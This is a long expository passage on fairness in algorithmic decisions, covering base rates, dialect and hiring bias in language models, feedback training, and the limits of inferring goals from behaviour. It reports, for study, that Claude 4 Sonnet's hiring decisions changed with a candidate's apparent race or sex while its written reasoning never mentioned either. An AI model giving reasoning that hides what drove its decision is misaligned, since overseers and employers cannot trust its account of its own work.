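Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that many disputes about criteria are really about this unobserved part. They distinguish three "spaces". The construct space contains what a decision maker would like to know, such as whether a college applicant has perseverance. The observed space contains what she can record, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes.

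Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar people similar decisions. If two people are within a small distance ε of each other in the construct space, which represents their real attributes, their decisions should be within ε′ of each other. An algorithm has only the observed space to work with, so it can guarantee this only if observed differences closely match real ones. Friedler and colleagues call that assumption "what you see is what you get". The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities for the task, so a large difference between them in the data comes from how those abilities were measured.

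Suppose applicants from group A average 70 on a test and those from group B average 60. Someone who believes the scores measure ability accurately will want the same cut-off for everyone. Someone who believes the groups are equally able will conclude that the test underrates group B by about ten points, and that a group A applicant with 68 and a group B applicant with 58 deserve the same decision. Each is being fair by their own assumption and will see the other's policy as discrimination. More scores from the same test would give both a better estimate of the gap, but wouldn't show whether it comes from ability or from the test.

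Other evidence could help, such as how people with equal scores later perform, as long as that measure isn't biased too. It's also possible that only part of the ten-point difference is real. People can accept "what you see is what you get" and still want to select more B's. If group B scores lower because it had worse schools, the difference in present skill may be both real and unjust. A firm whose goal is to overcome past inequities might accept some loss of accuracy to reduce that difference, while a firm that wants only the most skilled staff would not. So agreeing on the facts would settle part of the dispute, but would leave the disagreement about goals that Pinker had in mind.

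### Pinker on forbidden base rates

Pinker returned to the question in his book *Rationality* (2021), in a section on "forbidden base rates". This is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for group statistics that improve predictions but people consider wrong to use. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants had no objection to insurance executives who set premiums by each neighbourhood's history of fires. When they learned that the neighbourhoods also differed in racial composition, they condemned the executives for the same policy.

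Pinker begins with the uncomfortable observation that averages for almost any socially important variable differ between groups, whatever the cause. Anyone who wanted only the most accurate forecast of whether a person will repay a loan or commit a crime would start from the averages for that person's age, sex, race and religion. He then argues that refusing to do this is rational, because accuracy is only one of our goals. He gives four reasons for the refusal:

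- It is wrong to judge individuals by their race or sex, and since nobody wants such treatment, impartiality requires us to spare others from it.
- People won't trust a system, or keep to its rules, if it holds their biology or history against them.
- If oppression has left a group with worse averages, formulas that use those averages would "lock in those disadvantages forever". He adds that the problem is becoming acute now that deep learning networks hide the formulas.
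- A ban is a public commitment to equality and makes every kind of prejudice less respectable.

The third reason restates his remark to Russell about systems that copy the old proportions, and adds that a society might rationally accept "a small hit in predictive accuracy" to break the cycle.

Pinker's four reasons don't all support the same criterion, so an employer who accepts all of them would still have to choose between ignoring race and monitoring it. The first reason supports leaving race and sex out of the calculation, while the third supports changing the outcomes, and these policies can conflict. A model that isn't given group membership may still exclude group B by using addresses. To prevent that, engineers usually have to use group membership in training or in checking the results.

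Pinker also thinks that a ban is unworkable in two areas. An insurer that ignored group risks could pay out more than it collected, and adult women would subsidise the reckless driving of teenage boys. Social scientists also need base rates to tell whether unequal results come from present discrimination, such as employers turning women away, or from something else, such as fewer women applying. The exception for social science is convincing, because nobody can choose between these explanations without looking at the figures. The exception for insurance depends partly on law. Cao (2017) reports that American courts are not allowed to use group base rates to decide guilt and that European Union law stops insurers from using them to set premiums. Europeans can still buy insurance, so at least some bans on insurers are workable if they bind every insurer.

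### How people judge those who use base rates

After their experiment about doctors, nurses and a charity, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji tested a case in which the base rate does matter. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2018), they told participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. Nurses carry out some minor surgery and more doctors are men, so the statistical answer is the man. Only 7% of the 199 participants chose the man, and 93% said the two were equally likely.

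The participants then read about a person who had given the statistical answer. They rated his statement on how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was, giving it an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, participants could share 30 cents with such a person. They gave him 4 cents on average, but gave 10 cents to someone who had said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor.

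When the researchers asked people for their own estimates, the answers were different. Participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery put the chance that he was the doctor at 86.4%. Others, who learned that the woman had performed it, put her chance at 78.0%. Their own stated assumptions implied 87.7% and 72.2%, so participants used the base rate but somewhat overestimated the woman's chance of being the doctor.

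A final experiment tested both kinds of judgement in the same people. They first estimated how likely a man or a woman who had talked to air traffic control was to be the pilot, and gave the man 89.7% and the woman 67.8%. Then 79% said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average the participants criticised a person who favoured the man. Even those who gave that person the lowest possible ratings had thought the man more likely to be the pilot.

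Cao and colleagues offer a kinder explanation for this than hypocrisy. A sexist and a statistician might both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, and participants may themselves be using base rates when they infer that anyone who says so is probably a sexist. The condemnation also depends on the job. Participants were roughly neutral towards someone who made the same inference about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, although butchers are about as likely to be men as doctors are. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may hold stronger norms of equality about high-status professions.

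The participants were online workers who earned well under a dollar each, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other people. Still, the results suggest that asking the public may not reveal the right goal. The same person may want an accurate estimate in one question and equal treatment in the next, and those preferences may differ between doctors and butchers.

### Companies and governments that set the goal

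Google has had complaints about both kinds of choice. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Cao and colleagues report that Google's translation program turned two Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." That translation follows the base rates. In February 2024, Google's Gemini did the opposite when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, producing some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. After an outcry, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

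Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It defended the aim on the grounds that its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. Critics replied that the company had put its politics ahead of the truth and had falsified history. They were right about the soldiers, because a request for a particular army in a particular year has a factual answer. But if someone asks for "a doctor", a picture of a man, a picture of a woman and a set that matches the profession's actual proportions would all be accurate, so the choice depends on what the pictures are for. Google seems to have had a defensible goal but given the system a cruder one.

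American law has long included a rule that resembles demographic parity with exceptions. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may be liable for a practice that excludes one group much more than another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice is necessary for the job. As a rule of thumb, regulators have looked for selection rates below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. The managers in the hiring example selected B's at half the rate of A's, so they would fail this test.

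In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give enforcement of the disparate impact doctrine low priority. The order's stated objection is that fear of liability pushes employers to balance their staff by race, and so to treat individuals according to their race. Defenders of the doctrine answer that intentions are hard to prove, and that without it nobody would have to justify a system like the one that used addresses and hired nine A's for every B. Both sides have a point, since a firm often can't equalise outcomes without taking group membership into account. Congress had written disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order changed what federal agencies pursued but not an applicant's right to sue. In December 2025 the Justice Department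 also removed the doctrine from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025 and covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and cites as a warning a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts. Truthfulness is a good standard for pictures of the soldiers of 1943, but it helps less with COMPAS, where ProPublica and its critics both reported true figures, or with a picture of a doctor. An agency can't choose between equal error rates and calibration on grounds of accuracy alone, and people who care about different errors are unlikely to agree on which choice is neutral.

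The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and assessing credit, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, since a firm can't measure a disparity between groups it hasn't recorded. Critics of such duties object to the expense and to the collection of sensitive data. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion, so a developer that finds different base rates in its data must still decide which kind of inequality to remove.

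## What scale and instructions each do to bias in language models

Users can ask a language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, to avoid bias, whereas engineers who build an ordinary classifier have to turn fairness into a formula. Researchers can add or remove that request without changing the model, and they can give the same request to models of different sizes. This comes close to an experiment on Pinker's claim, because size is a rough measure of capability and the request changes what the model is supposed to do.

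### Predicting human text

Developers begin by training a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, mostly from the web. In this stage, called pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the word that really came next:

loss = −log₂ *P*(next word | all the words before it), averaged over the training text.

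Suppose nine in ten training sentences that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "her shift" and one in ten with "his shift". If the model gives "her" a probability of *q* and "his" the rest, its average loss is −0.9 log₂ *q* − 0.1 log₂(1 − *q*). The loss is 1.00 when *q* is 0.5, 0.47 when it is 0.9 and 0.68 when it is 0.99. It is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.9, the proportion in the text.

The same holds for every other word. Computer scientists call this average loss cross-entropy, and it is the sum of two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's, and it is zero only if they are identical. So a model does better at its stated objective by matching human writing more closely, including its stereotypes, much as a hiring system does better by matching past decisions.

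This loss penalises exaggeration, but if the software always prints the most likely word, it refers to every nurse as "her", just as the cut-off in the hiring example excluded every B.

A small model may not have learned the link between nurses and pronouns, and may give "her" a probability of only 0.6, while a larger one gets closer to 0.9. Greater capability can therefore increase bias under this objective. But human writing also contains many objections to stereotypes, and a capable model can learn those too.

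Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) compared models with the kind of text they learn from in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had each model complete 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. In 56 models that could simply continue a sentence, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from four collections of web text, the figures were 68% and 70%. About three-quarters of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on each measure.

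Model size made little difference. Across 13 model families, larger models were no more favourable to "we" and only very slightly more hostile to "they". Perhaps even a small model can learn that people write more kindly about themselves than about others, which would leave a larger one little more to learn.

### Changing what the model imitates or pursues

A pretrained model continues text, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually change this in two steps. In the first, instruction tuning, they train the model further to imitate examples of requests and good answers, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

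Hu and colleagues showed how much training text affects bias by training small models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are" before this training, and 361% higher afterward. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are" before it, and 550% higher afterward. When the researchers removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the posts before training, one model's biases ended up close to or below their original level, with no change in the model's size.

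The other step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, for which developers train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer. That prediction becomes a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for giving answer *y* to prompt *x*. The language model then learns to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(*P*(*y* | *x*)/*P*₀(*y* | *x*)).

*P*₀ is the model's probability for the answer before this training, and *P* is its probability now. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

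Suppose a pretrained model is three times as likely to describe somebody as "lazy" as it is to say "clever". If raters' preferences take one point off the reward for "lazy", and β is 0.5, the ratio falls from 3 to about 0.4. If the reward is the same for both words, the ratio stays at 3. Feedback therefore corrects the biases that raters notice and mark down, and in this idealised solution it leaves all other biases unchanged. A real network doesn't adjust each answer separately, so a correction in one place may spread to others, but only experiments can show whether it does.

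### Varying size and instructions together

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested eight models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and varied the amount of training on human feedback from 50 to 1,000 steps. Each model answered every question in three ways: with no special instruction, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a chance to write out some reasoning first.

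One test was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, which has 58,492 questions. A typical one describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The question doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. The bias score is 0 if wrong answers fit the stereotype and go against it equally often, and 1 if all of them fit it.

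Without an instruction, the score stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters and then rose to about 0.20 in larger models. All the models answered accurately when a question contained the missing fact, so the small models weren't just guessing. At 175 billion parameters, the request to avoid bias cut the score by about 43%, and the request with reasoning cut it by about 84%. More training on human feedback also lowered it, with or without the request.

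This supports Pinker's diagnosis for the largest model. The request contained no information about the grandfather, yet the model gave fewer stereotyped answers, so it must already have been able to avoid some of them. The 84% is harder to interpret, because writing out reasoning gives a model more computation as well as a different aim.

A pronoun test shows more clearly that one model can serve opposite goals. The models filled in the pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations, and the researchers compared how often they chose a female one with the share of women in each job. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. When the prompt told the largest model to avoid stereotypes and let it reason, the correlation fell close to 0, mostly because the model wrote "their". When the prompt gave the same model the actual percentage of women in each job and asked it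 to match that figure, the correlation rose close to 1. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better.

In the last test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a course, and only the student's race changes. After 800 steps of feedback training, a model with 52 billion parameters was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When instructed not to consider race, it was about 5 points more likely to admit the Black student. With the same instruction, the largest model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of feedback training and 10 points more likely after 1,000, reaching equal treatment at about 600 steps.

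Ganguli and colleagues say that overshooting may be desirable when a decision is meant to correct historical injustice. But the professor asked for recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", and a 10-point advantage violates that request just as a 10-point penalty would. The model seems to have learned something like avoiding unfairness to Black students as its goal, which is close to the professor's request but not the same.

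### The capability that a fairness instruction needs

Instructions did little for the smaller models. Ganguli and colleagues think instructions work only if a model can follow them and can represent ideas such as stereotyping. They think both abilities were sufficiently developed at about 22 billion parameters. An earlier study found that ethical advice in the prompt did not change the bias of a model with 345 million parameters.

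The exact threshold probably depends on how developers train a model. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes it by arguing that smaller models can also correct themselves. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) instead disputes that the ability is innate, concluding from behavioural tests and models' internal states that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. That would explain why an instruction can push a model past the target, since the model may be shifting its answers in a direction it associates with fairness without checking what fairness requires in the case.

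So for language models, the two halves of Pinker's distinction depend on each other, because a user can change the objective with a sentence only if the model is capable enough to understand it.

### Prejudice against a dialect

A model's answers about a group may not match how it treats the group's members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this without mentioning race. They gave 12 models short texts in either African American English ("I be so happy") or standard American English ("I am so happy") and measured which adjectives the models were likely to use for the writer. In half the tests, the two texts had the same meaning.

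When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, these covert associations were more negative than any that psychologists have recorded from Americans, including those from 1933. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain these associations.

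The models also assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of tests with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of tests with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Real courts don't try people this way, so the figures are better evidence that the association affects decisions than of how large the effect would be in practice.

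Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English. They also showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. We would expect this from the pretraining objective if the web contains mockery of the dialect that only a capable model can connect with it. The evidence for the trend is limited, because the largest size class apparently contained only one model.

In their preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues examined feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had not received it, with GPT-3.5, which had. They rated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for overt associations rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. (The journal version prints the first figure as 0.22, which doesn't fit the test statistic beside it.) The average for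 covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hofmann and colleagues write that feedback training widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice, which is true, but only because overt prejudice decreased. They also note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The raters' reward therefore gave the model no signal about this, and the pretrained associations survived, as the formula predicts. GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in ways other than feedback training, and all of these models are now several generations old.

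### Associations in models that pass the usual tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with a test adapted from psychology in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked eight models, all trained on human feedback, to pair each word in a list with one of two names or groups, such as Julia or Ben. The bias score adds the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype to the share of Ben's that do, then subtracts 1. The score is 1 if all of Julia's words concern weddings and all of Ben's concern the office, and 0 if the words are evenly mixed.

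GPT-4 had passed the ordinary bias tests, correctly answering that there was not enough information on 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. But in one response to the word test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Together, the eight models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and models with more parameters tended to show more bias.

The test does not allow a neutral answer, which probably explains some of the extreme scores. If a model had learned only a weak association between a word and a group but always chose the likelier pairing, the association would look total. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with human scores.

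They also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the white candidate for the executive post. Across the eight models, bias in decisions was weaker than bias in word pairings and had no clear relation to model size. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, much of the bias disappeared. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and women studying humanities 100%.

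*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast in newer and larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Asking a model to reconsider its answer may help. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked whether it could be wrong, though a question that hints at a mistake may lead a model to admit one even if it made none. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias only in some cases.

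Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. A model that hadn't learned that people associate women with weddings couldn't follow an instruction to avoid that association. The learned association is part of the model's capability, and the harm comes from using it to decide who leads which workshop.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

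Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models favoured Black and female applicants over white and male ones, the opposite of the bias that simply copying the past would produce. The researchers gave models real résumés, changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

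With a plain prompt, the warnings kept differences by race close to zero. Then the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap in interview rates grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

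The cause is unknown. Karvonen and Marks suspected the phrases about diversity in the company's description, but removing them made little difference. Feedback training that rewards visible fairness to disadvantaged groups could produce such a tilt, as it seems to have done in the law school test, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The results also conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards secretarial work. That test forced a choice between two people and two jobs of different status, while in this one the models, which were mostly newer, judged candidates one at a time. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large hiring study that found differences of only 1 to 2%, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the set-up.

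An employer could not have detected the bias from the models' written reasoning. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models internally. As a network processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. They averaged these for prompts about white people and for prompts about Black people, and took the difference as a direction that stands for race. They did the same for sex. For each new application they then applied this correction at every layer of the network:

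**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **v** is the list of numbers, **u** is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, so the correction sets every application's value along the direction to 1 and leaves the rest of **v** unchanged.

This brought the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, where deleting names would not have helped. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The correction removes information rather than giving the model a better goal or a clearer instruction, much as a hospital that has to use a cost label may do better with fewer predictors. It also enforces one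 aim, equal treatment of identical résumés. An employer who wanted to overcome past inequities might prefer the tilt towards Black and female candidates, but should have to ask for it.

### What developers measure now

Developers publish their own bias test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In two cards from 2026, Anthropic lists BBQ, political even-handedness and election integrity under bias and integrity. BBQ has been a weak test of leading models since GPT-4 got 98% of its ambiguous questions right. A model can also do well on BBQ and still make the associations that Bai and colleagues found.

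Political even-handedness concerns viewpoints rather than demographic groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines it as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and describes an automated test for it. Fortune (2025) reports the scores: 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and also trains Claude to be even-handed, so Claude's score partly measures how well Anthropic trained it to meet Anthropic's standard. The scores also can't show whether the differences between models come from their goals or their capability, because the models differ in both.

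### Which biases respond to what

The experiments used different models and measures, so the table compares only the direction of each effect.

| Bias | Larger model | Training on human feedback | Instruction to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction of African American English | Falls | Not tested | Not tested |
| Overt prejudice against African Americans | Falls | Falls | Not tested |
| Stereotyped answers on BBQ | Rises without an instruction | Falls | Falls in large models |
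| Pronouns that follow job statistics | No clear change | No clear change | Falls to about zero in the largest model |
| Covert prejudice against a dialect | Rises | No clear change | Not tested |
| Stereotyped word associations | Tends to rise | Still present afterwards | Not tested |
| Tilt towards Black and female candidates | Not tested | Present afterwards | Returns with realistic details |

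The ability to process a dialect is the clearest case of improvement from scale alone, and it is plainly a capability. Overt prejudice may also have decreased with scale, but feedback training probably explains part of the difference between smaller and larger models, since the largest models compared included GPT-3.5, which had received that training. For BBQ and pronouns, changing the objective reduced bias where scale had not, and it worked best in the most capable models.

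Dialect prejudice and word associations persisted in large models that had received feedback training. A change of objective might still remove them, because nobody had rewarded these models for treating the two dialects alike. The hiring results are harder to reconcile with Pinker's view. The employer stated the right goal in four different wordings, and the models followed it in a simple prompt but not in a realistic one. The models may have learned the wrong goal, or they may not have been capable enough to apply the right one in an unfamiliar setting. The interview rates are compatible with both explanations.

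## How to tell a wrong goal from insufficient capability

Collecting more interview rates of the same kind might never show whether the language models had the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't work out what someone wants from her behaviour alone, however much of it he sees.

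### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how a machine could learn people's goals by watching them, which is also part of Russell's proposal. The usual method assumes that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the researchers described a person as a combination of two things:

- A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it.
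- A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour. It contains all her skill, and also her false beliefs, forgetfulness and bad habits.

Her behaviour π is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit that behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is:

for every behaviour π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

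The proof takes one line. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a recruiter hires every qualified applicant from group A and nobody else. She may want good staff but no one from group B, and be excellent at getting what she wants. Or she may want good staff from both groups but be unable to recognise ability in applications from group B. She would make the same decisions in either case. Her decisions on new kinds of application might rule out a particular explanation, such as that she can't interpret grades from group B's schools. But whatever she does next, some account of how she turns goals into decisions will always be consistent with her having a fair goal.

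Most of these planners are absurd, so it is natural to look for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are also very simple:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- Her only wish is to do exactly what she does, and she always takes the action she wants most.
- Her only wish is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the action she wants least.

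They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Suppose the shortest description of the recruiter's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. Any explanation must contain nearly that much information, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations adds only a few instructions, perhaps 20 bits. A realistic explanation must also specify what she values, which applicants she misjudges and how, and might take 1,200 bits. An observer who halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would consider the absurd ones vastly more likely.

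Every explanation can also be reversed without changing the behavior it predicts, by flipping the sign of every number in the reward function and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The reversed explanation is almost the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish a recruiter who pursues a goal competently from one who has the opposite goal and gets everything wrong.

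Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. This is plausible because human mistakes vary in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

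People constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. They call them normative assumptions, and compare the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to Hume's problem of deriving what ought to be from what is. Anyone who diagnoses the biased recruiter also needs such an assumption, for example that she wouldn't knowingly turn away people who would make her firm money.

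### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs

Economists have the same difficulty with real employers. They usually distinguish prejudice, where an employer dislikes hiring members of a group, from statistical discrimination, where she uses the group's average productivity to guess an applicant's. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that she may be wrong about the average. A prejudiced employer has an objectionable goal, while an employer who acts on a false average may have an acceptable goal but lack the information to achieve it. Researchers can prove discrimination by sending out identical résumés under different names, but this doesn't show which kind of employer they have found.

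In the model that Bohren and colleagues use, an employer sees an applicant's test score and combines it with her belief about the group's average productivity. She hires the applicant if the resulting estimate reaches her standard for that group. The lowest score she will accept is

*s* = ((τ + η)/η) × *u* − (τ/η) × *m*.

Here *u* is her standard, *m* is what she believes the group's average is, τ is how tightly she believes its members cluster around that average, and η is how precise she believes the test is. In one example τ is 0.5 and η is 2, so *s* = 1.25*u* − 0.25*m*. Her standard for group A is 6 and she believes its average is 5, so she accepts members of A who score at least 6.25. She accepts members of group B only if they score at least 6.75. The table gives three possible explanations for the higher cutoff.

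| Explanation | Average she believes B's have | Standard she sets for B's | Score B's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief, no prejudice | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Correct belief, some prejudice | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| Too high an opinion of B's, more prejudice | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |

The true average for group B is 4.5. A researcher who knows this and assumes the employer does too will conclude that the employer is somewhat prejudiced, whichever explanation is right. An unprejudiced employer with correct beliefs would accept members of group B who score at least 6.375, so correcting a false belief would narrow the gap between the groups but not close it.

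Economists studying discrimination very often assumed that decision-makers' beliefs about groups were accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether prejudice or beliefs were responsible, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

They then ran an experiment to show how the assumption can mislead. First, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, saw each worker's nationality, sex and age, along with irrelevant details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire that worker. Employers earned a cent for each question a worker they hired had answered correctly. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. By the usual reasoning,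 the employers were prejudiced against Americans.

The researchers had also asked the employers how well they thought each group had done. The employers wrongly believed that Americans had done much worse than Indians, which explained most of the difference in offers. If anything, their preferences went slightly against Indians. The employers also underestimated how much lower women's scores were than men's. They offered women less than men, but the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in scores, which the usual reasoning would have mistaken for prejudice against men.

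A false belief can come from prejudice. To test for this, Bohren and colleagues told the employers how each group had actually performed, then asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The offers moved in the direction the true figures implied. People who held the beliefs only as an excuse for dislike would probably have ignored the correction, so this is fairly good evidence that many employers were simply mistaken, although some may have taken the figures as a hint about what the researchers expected.

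In the version of their paper published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues list another method, which is to vary what employers know about each applicant. In the example with test scores, B's need half a point more than A's when the employer sees one score. When she sees the average of ten scores from the same test, the difference falls to 0.05 if she is unprejudiced and wrongly believes that B's average 3, but only to 0.41 if she believes the groups are equal and sets a higher standard for B's. With more evidence about the individual, she relies less on her beliefs about the group but still applies the same standard. The additional evidence has to be of the same kind, because an employer might trust test scores more for one group and school grades more for the other.

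### Changing the objective and the capability separately

Investigators can often find out more about an AI system than about a recruiter, because the system's engineers wrote its objective down. They can use this record despite the theorem about planners and rewards, which applies to observers who have only behaviour to go on. Researchers who knew that the hospital software's target was cost could check whether it predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. It roughly did, which pointed to the objective. If its predictions had been much worse for Black patients, the researchers would have had reason to suspect its capability.

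Engineers who can retrain a system can also run an experiment. They train a weak and a strong model on the old objective, then a weak and a strong model on a new one, and compare the results. The next table gives invented figures for a hiring system. Each figure is the percentage of qualified A's the system selects minus the percentage of qualified B's it selects.

| Diagnosis | Weak model, old objective | Strong model, old objective | Weak model, new objective | Strong model, new objective |
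|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective is at fault | 20 | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Capability is at fault | 20 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| Ambiguous: only both changes together work | 20 | 17 | 16 | 3 |
| Ambiguous: either change works | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

In the top row, a stronger model makes the disparity slightly worse, while a new objective removes most of it even in a weak model. Pinker's diagnosis fits a system like this. In the second row, the new objective barely reduces the disparity until the model improves, as we would expect if the system had seen too few B's to judge them well.

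In the third row, neither change does much alone. A new objective lowers the disparity by 4 points if the engineers make that change first, but by 14 if they have already strengthened the model. They could therefore attribute either 4 or 14 of the 17 points they removed to the objective. Averaging the two gives 9, but this is only a convention for dividing an effect that needed both changes. Language models can behave like this when users ask them to be fair, because a small model may not understand the request, and even a large one may not act fairly unless asked.

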